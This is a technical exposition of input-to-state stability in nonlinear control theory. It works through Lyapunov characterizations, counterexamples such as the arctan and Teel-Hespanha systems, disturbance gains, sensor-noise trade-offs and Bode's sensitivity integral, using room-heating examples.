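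The theorem therefore supports ISS as the natural nonlinear version of a finite energy gain, but it does not make a slow system faster. Grüne and colleagues themselves wrote that the theorem has no practical consequences, since finding the coordinates is no easier than finding a Lyapunov function.

#### The excluded dimensions

The theorem originally excluded dimensions 4 and 5 because of the step in its proof that makes the level sets round. In n dimensions, a level set is a closed surface of dimension n − 1 with the general shape of a sphere, and the proof needs a smooth map with a smooth inverse from it to the round sphere. In 1999, topologists could guarantee such a map only for n ≤ 3 and n ≥ 6. The case n = 4 depended on the original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, used his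 result to extend the step to every dimension except 5. Nothing else in the 1999 proof depends on the dimension, so the theorem now covers n = 4.

For n = 5, the step depends on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is false. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, reported that OpenAI released two AI-written disproofs in December 2026 and that the proof checker Lean has a version of one of them. Some Lyapunov functions in five dimensions therefore have level sets that no map of the required kind makes round.

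Kvalheim and Sontag had proved that the conjecture is equivalent to a claim about undisturbed systems in five dimensions, that every smooth asymptotically stable system can be turned into y' = −y near its target by coordinates that are smooth away from the target. This claim must now fail for some systems, though continuous coordinates that do this still exist for all of them. The 1999 proof for ISS breaks down in dimension 5, but its conclusion could still be true, since an energy inequality does not require round level sets.

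The exceptions are unlikely to matter to an engineer. Jongeneel (2026) proved in *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse* that the level sets can be made round in every dimension, including 5, if the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable and *hyperbolic*. A stable equilibrium is hyperbolic if the linear part of the dynamics is enough to make nearby errors decay exponentially.

### Target sets

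If the target is a set A, we replace |x| in the definition with the distance from x to A. Suppose a room's heating and cooling act only when the temperature is outside the range from 19 to 21 °C, and then push it back at a rate of k times its distance from the range. Without disturbance, every temperature in the range is an equilibrium, but none is asymptotically stable, because a small push can move the room permanently from one to another. The range as a whole is asymptotically stable. With a disturbance of at most D, the distance to the range satisfies the usual input-to-state stability bound, with a lasting part of D/k.

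The target set can be unbounded. For example, one can test whether a system forgets its starting state by running two copies of it and taking all pairs of equal states as the target. The two copies may then go anywhere in the state space, provided that they approach each other.

### Outputs

Often only part of the state matters, such as the temperature of a room but not the internal settings of its controller. Let y = h(x) now denote this part, the *output*. A system is *input-to-output stable* if

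|y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖).

The starting term depends on the entire starting state, not just the starting output. Sontag gives the example of a room-temperature controller that adds up past errors in an integrator. The room can be at exactly the right temperature when the controller is switched on and still overshoot, because the integrator starts with the wrong total. This property also has a Lyapunov test, in which V needs to be large only where the output is large.

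When we can measure the output but not the state, we may want to infer the state's size. *Input/output-to-state stability* bounds |x(t)| by the sum of a decaying term that depends on the initial state, a gain function of the disturbance, and a gain function of the output. The state therefore cannot keep growing while the disturbance and the output both stay small. For any system with this property, we can build a second system that uses the disturbance and the measured output to compute an eventual upper bound on the size of the state.

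### Adding a constant

Some errors remain even when the disturbance is zero. A system is *input-to-state practically stable* if, for some constant c ≥ 0,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖) + c.

Suppose the thermometer in the proportionally heated room reads half a degree too high. The equation becomes x' = −k(x + 0.5) + d, and the bound becomes e^(−kt)|x(0)| + D/k + 0.5. Draught-proofing reduces the second term but does not change the 0.5.

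Sontag notes that practical ISS is equivalent to ISS with respect to some closed and bounded set. For the room, this set can be the single temperature where the undisturbed room comes to rest, half a degree below the set temperature. We could also keep the set temperature as the target and treat the thermometer's bias as a disturbance of 0.5k, which makes the room ISS in the ordinary sense. All three descriptions give the same lasting error of at most D/k + 0.5 from the set temperature. The constant in practical ISS is the better choice when nobody can reduce the bias, but treating the bias as a disturbance makes sense if someone might recalibrate the thermometer.

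## Systems that return to target but fail under lasting disturbance

Unlike a linear system, a nonlinear one can be globally asymptotically or even exponentially stable without being ISS. Whether it is ISS depends largely on how strong the correction is far from the target. Some systems that are not ISS still have a weaker form of the property.

### A correction that levels off

The proportionally heated room has a correction −kx that grows without limit, which no real heater can provide. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives an example with a limited correction:

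x' = −arctan x + d.

The correction always points towards the target, so the undisturbed system is globally asymptotically stable. But its strength never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so under a constant disturbance of 2, x' is always at least about 0.43. If x is in degrees and time in hours, the room drifts at least another 10 °C from its setting every day.

Under a constant disturbance D below the ceiling of π/2, the state settles where arctan x = D, so the error is tan D. This is 1.6 for D = 1, 14 for D = 1.5 and about 1,256 for D = 1.57. No disturbance of size at most D can sustain a larger error, whatever the starting state. The system is therefore *small-disturbance ISS* with gain tan s for disturbances smaller than π/2.

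A disturbance above the limit does only temporary harm if it stops. Because the correction never pushes the state outwards, the error can rise by at most the accumulated disturbance ∫|d| ds. Three hours at strength 2 add at most 6 °C, and afterwards the room returns to its setting. *Integral ISS* generalizes this. It requires a class KL function β and class K-infinity functions α and σ such that, for every start and every disturbance,

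α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ σ(|d|) ds.

There is a Lyapunov test for this too. Angeli, Sontag and Wang proved that a system is integral ISS if and only if it has a smooth V, unbounded at infinity, with

V' ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

where α now only has to be continuous and positive away from the target. It may level off or even fade, whereas an ISS-Lyapunov function needs an α that grows without limit. For the arctan system, Sontag uses V = x arctan x, for which V' ≤ −(arctan|x|)² + 2|d|.

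Integral ISS alone guarantees little under lasting disturbances. If d stays at 0.01 forever, the integral grows without limit, and so does the bound. Small-disturbance ISS guarantees that the arctan system's state stays bounded under a steady disturbance of 0.01. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) calls the combination of the two properties *strong integral ISS*.

### A correction that fades with distance

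Things get worse if the correction weakens far from the target. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, consider the discrete-time update

x(n+1) = x(n) − 2x(n)/(1 + x(n)²) + w(n),

which is gradient descent on the cost ln(1 + x²) with an added error w. Without w, the function V = ln(1 + x²) changes at each step by

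ln(1 − 4x⁴/(1 + x²)³),

which is negative except at x = 0. The target is therefore globally asymptotically stable.

For large x, the correction is only about 2/x. With w constant at 0.01, the correction balances the disturbance where 2x/(1 + x²) = 0.01, at x = 0.005 and x = 199.995. A state that starts just below the larger value moves inwards and converges to 0.005, while one that starts above it moves outwards forever, eventually by nearly 0.01 a step. Reducing w raises this threshold, which is about 2/w, but some starting states always lie beyond it. No positive limit on the disturbance works for every starting state, so the system is not small-disturbance ISS.

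The system is still *locally ISS*. *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional control systems* (2012) defines this as satisfying the ISS bound when the starting error and the disturbance are both within set limits. Even close to the target, the gain can be large. A constant w of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.005, but a w that alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 can sustain an error of 0.17, because small errors in this system change sign at every step and an alternating disturbance can reinforce them each time.

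Without disturbance, a state at 200 does return, but slowly. Because x² falls by about 4 a step, the return takes about 10,000 steps. In a simulation of a few hundred steps, the state would hardly move, so it would be hard to tell whether it was going to return.

### Disturbances that act through the state

In both of these systems the disturbance adds to the motion in the same way everywhere. It can also multiply the state, as in

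x' = (−1 + u)x,

where u is the disturbance. We might think of x as the size of a bacterial colony that dies off at rate 1, and of u as a supply of nutrients that raises its growth rate. At x = 0 the disturbance has no effect at all. But with u constant at 2, x' = x, and any colony that is not already extinct grows exponentially.

Limiting u to values between 0 and 1 prevents growth but does not produce ISS. At u = 1 the state never moves, so the error stays at its initial value, and no gain function of u alone can bound it. *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* uses this system to show that a stable system whose state converges whenever its input converges to zero need not be ISS.

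If |u| stays below some c < 1, the error decays at rate 1 − c or faster, so the system is small-disturbance ISS. It is also integral ISS. The solution satisfies |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−t)e^U, where U = ∫₀ᵗ|u| ds, and hence

ln(1 + |x(t)|) ≤ ln(1 + |x(0)|e^(−t)) + U.

The logarithm is the α in the definition of integral ISS, and without it an accumulated disturbance could not bound exponential growth. Sontag's general result is that *bilinear* systems, x' = (A + ΣuᵢAᵢ)x + Bu, where the uᵢ are the components of u, are integral ISS exactly when the linear system x' = Ax is asymptotically stable, though in general they are not ISS. He also gives the example of a robot arm that is integral ISS but not ISS, because it can resonate with the motion it is meant to follow.

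A disturbance whose effect grows faster than the state is more dangerous. The system x' = −x + ε(1 + x²) served earlier as an example of practical stability, with ε a fixed parameter. Sontag treats the same quantity as a disturbance u(t):

x' = −x + (x² + 1)u.

If u(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), a state that starts at √2 follows x(t) = √(2t + 2) and grows without bound, even though the disturbance decays to zero. If u is constant at 1, a state that starts on target reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. From x = 1,000, the same disturbance takes only 0.001 units, so even a very small accumulated disturbance can drive the state to infinity. The system is therefore not integral ISS either, though it is still locally ISS.

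This example comes from a natural piece of control design. Suppose that an engineer wants to stabilize x' = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is now the control. The obvious choice, u = −2x/(x² + 1) + v, cancels the nonlinearity and gives x' = −x when v = 0. Any error v in the control then acts exactly as above. Sontag's remedy is to subtract a further x from the control, which gives

x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)v.

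The cubic term now dominates the disturbance far from the target, and the system is ISS. A constant disturbance of v = 1 leaves an error of only 0.57. Both controllers make the undisturbed system globally asymptotically stable, so a designer who checked only that property would have no reason to prefer the second.

### Exponential stability and a vanishing disturbance

One might blame these failures on slow convergence or on rapidly growing terms. In 2003, Sontag and Krichman, in *An example of a GAS system which can be destabilized*, constructed a globally asymptotically stable system that an additive disturbance with a finite integral can destabilize. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, found a simpler one that is also globally exponentially stable. It has two state variables:

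x₁' = g(x₁x₂)x₁,
x₂' = −2x₂ + d.

The function g is continuous and lies between −1 and 1. It equals −1 when the product x₁x₂ is at most 1/2 or at least 3/2, and it equals 1 when the product is 1. So x₁ normally shrinks like e^(−t), but it can grow while the product is between 1/2 and 3/2.

Without disturbance, the state cannot stay in the window for long. The product p = x₁x₂ satisfies p' = −(2 − g(p))p, so it shrinks at a rate of at least 1 and crosses from 3/2 to 1/2 in at most ln 3, or 1.1, units of time. During the crossing, x₁ grows at most threefold instead of shrinking by up to a factor of three. That costs at most a factor of nine, and hence

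|x(t)| ≤ 9e^(−t)|x(0)|.

A disturbance can hold the state in the window. If x₂(0) = 1/x₁(0) and d(t) = x₂(0)e^(−t), then x₂ decays like e^(−t) instead of e^(−2t), just slowly enough for x₁ to grow like e^t while the product x₁x₂ stays at 1. If x₁ starts at 1,000, the disturbance starts at 0.001. After 10 units of time, x₁ is 22 million and the disturbance is less than a ten-millionth. When x₁ starts larger, a smaller disturbance is enough.

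This system is also not integral ISS. Suppose some V satisfied the integral ISS test. The disturbance enters additively, so at each state V' is a straight-line function of d. By the test, V' is at most zero when d = 0 and at most σ(1) when d = ±1, so it is at most σ(1)|d| when d is between −1 and 1. V could then rise by at most σ(1) times the accumulated disturbance, which is finite here. But x₁ goes to infinity, and therefore so does V, which is a contradiction.

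#### Which growth condition rules it out

Limiting how fast a system moves is not enough to prevent this failure. In Teel and Hespanha's example, the undisturbed speed is at most 2|x|, so it grows no faster than linearly. But the system does not satisfy a *global Lipschitz condition*, which requires a single constant L such that the velocities at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. At x₁ = 1,000, the states with x₂ = 0.0005 and x₂ = 0.001 are 0.0005 apart, but their velocities differ by 2,000, which is 4 million times that distance. This window of x₂ values narrows as x₁ grows, so the ratio has no upper limit.

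If a globally exponentially stable system satisfies the Lipschitz condition, a standard theorem that Teel and Hespanha cite gives a Lyapunov function V that lies between a|x|² and b|x|², falls at a rate of at least c|x|² without disturbance, and has a gradient of at most m|x|. An additive disturbance of size at most D adds at most m|x|D to V', so V still falls whenever |x| > (m/c)D. By the argument for ultimate bounds, the lasting error is at most (m/c)√(b/a)D, and the system is ISS with a linear gain. Exponential stability is also needed, because the arctan system satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 but is not ISS.

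The harmful disturbance may come from a second stable system. When a controller cannot measure the state, it often uses an estimate whose error decays over time. Designing the controller and estimator separately is convenient, but Teel and Hespanha's example implies that the combined system can diverge even if each part is globally exponentially stable.

In their discrete-time version, each step multiplies x₁ by a function of x₁x₂ that is 0 at 0 and 2 at 1, and replaces x₂ with the disturbance. Without a disturbance, this system reaches its target from anywhere in two steps, but a disturbance that halves at each step can make x₁ double at each step. The system is still integral ISS, which is a weak guarantee in discrete time because it is equivalent to global asymptotic stability there, as Cui and colleagues note. The integral ISS bound allows x₁ to keep growing because σ can rise very steeply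 from zero. If σ(s) = 1/ln(1/s) for small s, for example, the halving disturbance contributes terms proportional to 1/n, whose sum is infinite. The bound then grows without limit even though the disturbance has a finite sum.

#### Why a simulation may miss it

Astolfi (2007), in *A Remark on an Example By Teel-Hespanha With Applications to Cascaded Systems*, argued that unstable behaviour of this kind may be nongeneric, meaning that it occurs only in exceptional cases, and that simulations may not detect it. In the original example, the window for x₂ is 0.001 wide at x₁ = 1,000, so a start chosen at random with x₂ between −1 and 1 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing in it. Even from a start inside the window, if g reaches 1 only when the product is exactly 1, a disturbance 1% weaker than the one above lets the product fall below 1, and the state eventually leaves the window and converges.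 Random trials would therefore probably suggest that the system is robust.

A constant disturbance needs no such tuning. If d is constant and positive, x₂ settles at d/2. If x₁ starts far enough out, it then shrinks only until the product x₁x₂ reaches a value between 1 and 3/2 where g is zero, which leaves x₁ above 2/d. So a lasting disturbance of 0.1 can leave an error of more than 20, and one of 0.001 an error of more than 2,000. Simulations with constant disturbances and distant starts would reveal this quickly, but someone who expects small disturbances to cause small errors may not think to run them.

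### What survives near the target

All these systems behave well if they start close to the target and the disturbance is small enough. Angeli and Praly (2011), in *Stability Robustness in the Presence of Exponentially Unstable Isolated Equilibria*, cite a lemma of Sontag and Wang's by which local asymptotic stability implies local ISS. The reason is that on a small ball around the target nothing can level off, fade or blow up. Take a smooth Lyapunov function V for the undisturbed system, which exists by Massera's theorem if the dynamics are smooth. On the ball its gradient is bounded, and a small disturbance changes the velocity by at most a constant times |d|. Hence

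V' ≤ −α(|x|) + c|d|

for some constant c and some α of class K. This is the ISS-Lyapunov inequality, restricted to the ball. The earlier proof still works as long as the disturbance is too weak to push the state out of the ball.

An asymptotically stable system with smooth dynamics is therefore also totally stable, so it always withstands some persistent disturbance, though perhaps only a small one. The aircraft diverges from its path if it starts more than a centimetre away, because its distance r from the path, in metres, follows r' = −r(1 − (r/0.01)²). Its correction is at most about 0.0038 metres per unit of time, and a steady outward drift stronger than that carries it away even if it starts exactly on the path.

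If the target is globally asymptotically stable, the system has a *robustness margin* ρ(|x|), like the ISS systems in Sontag and Wang's proof, and disturbances below this margin do not prevent convergence. The systems above differ in how the margin behaves at large errors. For an ISS system it can grow without limit. For the arctan system it must stay below arctan|x|, so it levels off, and for the update with the fading correction it must shrink roughly like 2/|x|. Cui and colleagues turn this into a test for small-disturbance ISS, which requires a function V that falls whenever the disturbance is below some class K function of V. If that class K function is also unbounded, the system is ISS.

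The margin depends on the dynamics being continuous. Sontag describes a controller that steers a state around a circle to a target at the bottom, clockwise from the right half and counterclockwise from the left. Suppose the state is just left of the top but the sensor places it just right of the top. The controller then moves it clockwise over the top. If the next sensor error is in the other direction, the controller moves the state back, and it can chatter around the top indefinitely. Arbitrarily small sensor errors can cause this. Sontag's solution is to keep to the chosen direction for a minimum time before measuring again, which gives practical stability instead of convergence.

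### More than one equilibrium

On the circle, no continuous rule can bring every state to the bottom. States on either side of the bottom must move towards it, in opposite directions around the circle, so the velocity must be zero at some other point. A state that starts at this second equilibrium stays there. The system therefore cannot be ISS with respect to the bottom, because an undisturbed ISS system converges to its target from every starting state.

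Enlarging the target does not always help. Suppose a system in the plane has two stable equilibria and we take both as the target. Their basins of attraction are disjoint open sets, which cannot cover the plane because it is connected, so some states converge to neither equilibrium. If we also add the unstable equilibria, the target is no longer stable, because states that start near an unstable equilibrium can move far from the target before converging.

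The states left out are often very few. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging down from almost every starting state. The exceptions are the states from which it comes to rest exactly upright, and they form a curve with zero area in the plane of angles and angular velocities. *A Compositional Approach to Certifying the Almost Global Asymptotic Stability* (2023) uses the general version of this fact, which is that the starting states that converge to unstable hyperbolic equilibria lie on countably many surfaces of lower dimension than the state space, so together they have zero volume.

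Angeli and Praly extend this idea to disturbed systems. A system is *almost globally ISS* with respect to a closed and bounded target set if two conditions hold. The set must be asymptotically stable without disturbance. There must also be a gain γ such that, for each disturbance d, the long-run distance to the set is at most γ(‖d‖) from all initial states outside some set of zero volume. This excluded set may differ for each disturbance, so the disturbance must not react to the state. Someone who watches the pendulum and pushes it in response can balance it upright from many initial states.

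Angeli had asked in 2009 whether the pendulum with friction has this property under an outside torque, and he and Praly proved that it does. Their theorem applies to systems with finitely many stable equilibria under three conditions:

1. Some Lyapunov function falls everywhere except at the equilibria when there is no disturbance.
2. Each unstable equilibrium is isolated, and the linear part of the dynamics there pushes the state away exponentially in at least one direction.
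3. Disturbed states eventually come within a bound that depends only on the size of the disturbance.

The second condition is essential. Angeli and Praly show this with an example on a circle, and the following equation behaves in the same way:

θ' = −sin θ (1 + cos θ − d).

With d = 0, every state except θ = π converges to θ = 0. The linear part of the dynamics at π is zero, so nearby states move away slowly. With d constant at 0.01, π becomes stable, and all states that start within 8 degrees of it, about 4.5% of the circle, converge to it. With a smaller d, fewer starting states converge to π, but those that do still end up half a turn from the target.

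Almost global ISS also does not determine which of several stable equilibria the state ends up near. The system x' = x − x³ + d meets all three conditions and has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 when undisturbed. Under a constant disturbance of 0.3, a state that starts at −1 settles near −0.79. At 0.4 there is no negative equilibrium, and the state settles near 1.16. When that disturbance stops, the state converges to 1. Its distance to the set {−1, 1} returns to zero, but the state does not return to −1, where it started.

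## Disturbance gain as a measure of how firmly a target is held

Every ISS system stays within some distance of its target under a bounded disturbance, but that distance can be a tenth of a degree for one system and a hundred degrees for another. The gain relates this distance to the size of the disturbance. In a linear system the lasting error grows in proportion to the disturbance, so a single number describes the gain. Karafyllis (2020), in *On the Relation of IOS-Gains and Asymptotic Gains For Linear Systems*, suggests the smallest valid number as a measure of sensitivity to disturbances. The smaller this number, the more firmly the system holds its target.

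### Computing the gain of a linear system

For x' = Ax + Bd, Sontag's estimate limits the lasting error to the peak disturbance times

‖B‖ ∫₀^∞ ‖e^(sA)‖ ds.

Here the matrix e^(sA) maps a state to where it would be s units of time later without disturbance, and ‖e^(sA)‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any state. The whole expression bounds the *peak-to-peak* gain, the largest possible ratio of peak error to peak disturbance for a system that starts on target. This bound can be far too high, because it combines the strongest effect of the disturbance with the slowest decay, even if they occur in different parts of the state. In the system x₁' = −0.01x₁, x₂' = −x₂ + d, the formula gives 100, but the true gain is 1 because the disturbance never reaches the slow variable x₁.

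For one disturbance and one measured quantity y = Cx, there is an exact formula, which *Computing Bounds on $L_{\infty}$-induced Norm for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2022) states as

∫₀^∞ |h(t)| dt, with h(t) = Ce^(tA)B.

The function h is the *impulse response*, the movement of y after a single brief kick. The worst disturbance stays at full strength, and its sign at each moment is such that all its past effects add up. If h is never negative, the worst disturbance pushes steadily in one direction. This is the case for the room, where h is e^(−kt).

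A weight on a lightly damped spring behaves differently. If x'' + 0.1x' + x = d, a constant disturbance of 1 moves the weight by 1. A sine wave of amplitude 1 near the spring's natural frequency moves it by 10, and a disturbance that switches between +1 and −1 in step with the swings moves it by 12.7, which is the exact peak gain. Testing with only constant disturbances would therefore overestimate the spring's firmness by a factor of more than twelve.

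Such large errors can recur long after the start. Karafyllis proved that, for a broad class of stable linear systems, including many with delays, the smallest gain that covers the entire trajectory equals the smallest gain that covers only the long run. Intuitively, a disturbance can produce a large error, stop until the system has almost settled, and then produce it again.

### Peak gain and energy gain

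In *H-infinity control*, engineers instead design to limit the *energy gain*. This is the largest possible ratio of the square root of the accumulated squared error to the same quantity for the disturbance. For a linear system, it equals the largest factor by which the system amplifies any sine wave, which is 10 for the spring.

A lasting disturbance has infinite energy, but we can divide both integrals by the elapsed time. The energy gain then bounds the long-run root-mean-square error, though individual peaks can be higher. Someone paying for wasted heat might care most about this average, but a grower whose seedlings die at 5 °C needs a bound on the peak error.

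*Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) shows that, with one disturbance and one measured output, the peak gain is at least the energy gain and at most 2n times it, where n is the number of state variables, provided that the disturbance does not act on the output directly. For the spring, n = 2, so an energy gain of 10 implies a peak gain between 10 and 40. The two gains are equal if h is never negative, because its integral is then the response to a constant disturbance, as *Polyhedral Estimation of L-1 and L-infinity Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems* (2022) notes. For the room, both gains are 1/k.

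### Fast return, weak hold

It is natural to assume that a system that returns quickly to its target also holds it firmly. For the room this is true, since k sets both the rate of return and the gain. With two variables it can fail badly:

x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂,
x₂' = −x₂ + d.

Both eigenvalues of A are −1, the same as for the single equation x' = −x + d, so in both systems the error eventually decays at about the rate e^(−t). But a constant disturbance of 1 moves the single variable to 1, while in the pair it moves x₂ to 1 and x₁ to 100. The impulse response of x₁, 100te^(−t), is never negative and has integral 100, so no disturbance of size 1 can push x₁ farther than that. Replacing 100 with a million raises the gain to a million but leaves the eigenvalues at −1.

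The large coupling also has an effect without any disturbance. Starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₁ rises to about 37 before it returns. Measuring the late decay would not reveal this rise.

A slow system can also be firm. If a heater changes its output by 100 watts for each degree of error, a steady draught that removes 200 watts leaves a lasting error of 2 °C, however heavy the building is. In a light hut that needs 200 watt-hours to warm by one degree, k is 0.5 per hour and an error halves in 83 minutes. In a stone house with ten times the heat capacity, halving the error takes 14 hours. The stone house recovers more slowly, but the steady draught cools it no further than the hut. Short draughts affect it less, because they end before the stone cools much.

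In nonlinear systems, fast convergence does not guarantee any firmness. Teel and Hespanha's system converges exponentially to its target from every starting point, but a small decaying disturbance can drive it to infinity, so no disturbance gain can bound its response.

### What the number depends on

A gain has the units of the error divided by those of the disturbance. In degrees per watt, the hut and the stone house have the same gain. If we express the draught in degrees per hour, the gains are 2 and 20, and the stone house looks ten times weaker, because the same 200 watts now count as a much smaller disturbance there. Similarly, if we measure x₁ in units a hundred times as large and call the result y, the pair of equations becomes y' = −y + x₂, x₂' = −x₂ + d, and the gain falls from 100 to 1. Whether a gain of 100 is large depends on how much an error of 100 in x₁ matters.

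Nonlinear coordinate changes make the energy gain even less informative. Grüne and colleagues proved that almost any ISS system has an energy gain of 1 in suitable coordinates for the state and the disturbance. A follow-up, *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability* (2024), treats x' = −x + d as the canonical system with this gain. With S = x²/2, we have S' = −x² + xd ≤ (d² − x²)/2, and integrating shows that the accumulated squared error is at most x(0)² plus the accumulated squared disturbance. Ranking systems by energy gain therefore requires fixed coordinates, since otherwise nearly all ISS systems could have the same gain.

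Sontag's theory was not meant to rank systems, so this is not a flaw in it. Sontag describes the theory's viewpoint as "topological" rather than "metric", and compares it to asking only whether a linear system's gain is finite. A quantity that stays the same under every change of coordinates cannot measure how many degrees a room's temperature drifts.

Another problem is that most computed gains are only upper bounds. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives a standard matrix test that bounds the peak gain by finding an ellipsoid that the disturbed state cannot leave. For the lightly damped spring, the best bound from this test is 14.2, and the true gain is 12.7. That is quite good, but for nonlinear systems we often have no true value to compare with. Chaillet and Ito, in *A sensitivity trade-off arising in small-gain design for nonlinear systems*,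 point out that we cannot tell from a Lyapunov inequality whether the system is really sensitive or the inequality is merely loose.

Proving that a system holds its target weakly requires a disturbance that causes a large error. A constant disturbance is often the easiest to try, because its effect can be found by solving f(x, d) = 0.

### Input-to-state dynamical stability

Even a sharp ISS gain leaves something out. If the disturbance gradually fades, ISS guarantees that the error fades too, but the bound gives no explicit rate. Grüne, in *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization*, designed a variant that does. It requires

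|x(t)| ≤ max{μ(σ(|x(0)|), t), ν(t)},

where ν(t) is the largest value of μ(γ(|d(τ)|), t − τ) over all past times τ. Here μ is a class KL function that describes a decay in one variable, so that μ(r, 0) = r and decaying for time t and then for time s is the same as decaying for t + s. Each past disturbance acts like a starting error of size γ(|d(τ)|) that has been decaying ever since. Grüne calls μ the *decay rate*, σ the *overshoot gain* and γ the *robustness gain*.

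For the room, given any fixed λ between 0 and 1, the disturbance cancels at most a fraction λ of the correction whenever |d| ≤ λk|x|, so the error falls at a rate of at least (1 − λ)k. This gives σ(r) = r, γ(r) = r/(λk) and μ(r, t) = re^(−(1−λ)kt). With k = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the robustness gain is 2.5 and the guaranteed rate is 0.1 per hour.

Suppose a draught starts at 1 °C per hour and fades like e^(−0.1t). If the room starts on target, the bound is 2.5e^(−0.1t). The actual error is 2.5(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.5t)), which approaches the bound over time, so the bound leaves little room for improvement in this case.

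As λ approaches 1, the robustness gain falls towards the true gain of 2, but the guaranteed decay rate also falls towards zero. Moving λ towards 0 raises both. Grüne considers this trade-off typical. Because of it, quoting a robustness gain without its decay rate is a little misleading.

This property is equivalent to ISS, and the robustness gain need only be slightly larger than the ISS gain. The difference is in the Lyapunov function, which must satisfy |x| ≤ V(x) ≤ σ(|x|). An ordinary ISS-Lyapunov function can be rescaled freely, so the decay rate and gains read from it may not be those of the error |x|. Here, V(x) is itself an upper bound on the error. Grüne proved that such functions represent the decay rate and both gains exactly if they are allowed to be discontinuous.

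The robustness gain also gives an explicit robustness margin, γ⁻¹(|x|). For the room with λ = 0.8, this margin is 0.4 °C per hour for each degree of error. For the cubic system x' = −x³ + d, Grüne's choice of λ = 3/4 gives a robustness gain of (4D/3)^(1/3). At D = 8, the gain is 2.2, close to the true lasting error of 2. All these numbers still depend on the units.

### With and without the regulator

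We can judge a regulator's contribution by comparing the gain with the regulator on and off. A warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, so part of its correction happens without heating. Suppose this leakage accounts for 0.1 of the total k = 0.5 per hour, and the heating for the other 0.4. Under a disturbance of up to 1 °C per hour, the room drifts by up to 10 °C with the heating off and 2 °C with it on, so the heating makes the hold five times as firm.

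The units cancel in this ratio, so it is the same in degrees Fahrenheit or in watts. Nonlinear coordinates still change it. For example, if we measure the error by its cube root, a ratio of five becomes about 1.7. But both numbers now refer to the same room and the same draught, which removes most of the arbitrariness in practice.

To show that a regulator reduces the error at least fivefold, we need an upper bound on the error with the regulator and an error that actually occurs without it. An upper bound of 10 °C on the error without the heating might be loose, and using it would then overstate how much the heating helps. If a system diverges without its regulator, the ratio is infinite, and comparing the errors after a fixed time is more useful.

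The improvement also depends on how fast the disturbance varies. For a sine wave of angular frequency ω, the ratio of the error with the heating to the error without it is

|S(iω)| = √((ω² + 0.01)/(ω² + 0.25)),

where S is the *sensitivity function*. It is 0.2 for a constant disturbance, 0.50 for a daily cycle and 0.997 for an hourly one. The room barely moves under an hourly cycle, but the heating deserves almost no credit for that, because the room's own heat capacity does the work. A small gain alone would not reveal this. For Flint's optimizing systems, which must withstand perturbations, the same comparison can separate what the optimizing process contributes from what would have happened anyway.

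### The price of trusting the sensor

Stronger correction reduces the gain, but there are reasons to limit it. One reason is that a regulator responds to measurements rather than to the error itself, so it also feeds measurement noise into the system. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists this among the bad properties of feedback, along with the risk of instability.

Let the thermometer read x + n, where n is its error, and let K be the strength of the heating's correction. Then

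x' = −0.1x − K(x + n) + d.

If |d| ≤ D and |n| ≤ N, the lasting error is at most D/(0.1 + K) + KN/(0.1 + K). The table shows both terms for D = 1 °C per hour and N = 0.5 °C.

| Correction strength K (per hour) | Error from the draught | Error from the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.00 °C | 0.40 °C |
| 4 | 0.24 °C | 0.49 °C |
| 40 | 0.02 °C | 0.50 °C |

Strong correction makes the room temperature follow the thermometer reading, including its errors. The total still falls in this example, but never below 0.5 °C. At K = 40, a sudden misreading of half a degree also makes the controller call for an extra 20 °C per hour of heating or cooling, which few heaters could supply. Kergus and Åström (2020), in *Control System Synthesis Basics II*, describe both effects for a general linear loop. If P is the system's response and C is the controller's, disturbances reach the output through P/(1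 + PC), and noise reaches the controls through −C/(1 + PC). Raising C shrinks the first expression and enlarges the second.

Lowering K toward 0 instead makes the controller barely respond to its thermometer. At K = 0 the noise has no effect, but the draught again moves the room's temperature by 10 °C. Chaillet and Ito prove a version of this trade-off for two nonlinear systems in a loop. Tuning one system can make the effect of its own disturbances as small as desired. But under the mild condition that some disturbance can work against the other system, no such tuning can eliminate the effect of disturbances that enter that system.

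In nonlinear systems, sensor errors can make the state diverge as well as shift the target. For example, the feedback u = −x³ − x stabilizes x' = x³ + u by reducing it to x' = −x, provided the measurement is exact. If the sensor reads 0.01 too low, the cancellation fails by about 0.03x², and every state above about 33 diverges. A smaller error raises this threshold but does not remove it. The stronger feedback u = −2x³ − x prevents the divergence because a −x³ term remains after the cancellation.

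Such a fix does not always exist. Randy Freeman showed in 1995 that some nonlinear systems can be globally stabilized by feedback from exact measurements, yet no feedback that depends only on the currently measured state keeps them globally stable under small sensor errors. By contrast, Sontag had proved in 1989 that any system that feedback can stabilize also has a feedback, usually a different one, that makes it ISS with respect to errors in the control action.

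### Bode's sensitivity integral

Another cost appears even with a perfect sensor. In the room, |S| is below 1 at every frequency, so the heating never makes any disturbance worse. Most real regulators cannot achieve this, because of a theorem of Hendrik Bode's. Write L for the loop's frequency response, so that S = 1/(1 + L), and suppose that L and S are both stable and rational, meaning ratios of polynomials. If L falls off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω², then

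∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0.

ln|S| is negative at frequencies where the regulator reduces errors, so it must be positive at other frequencies, where the regulator amplifies them. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere.

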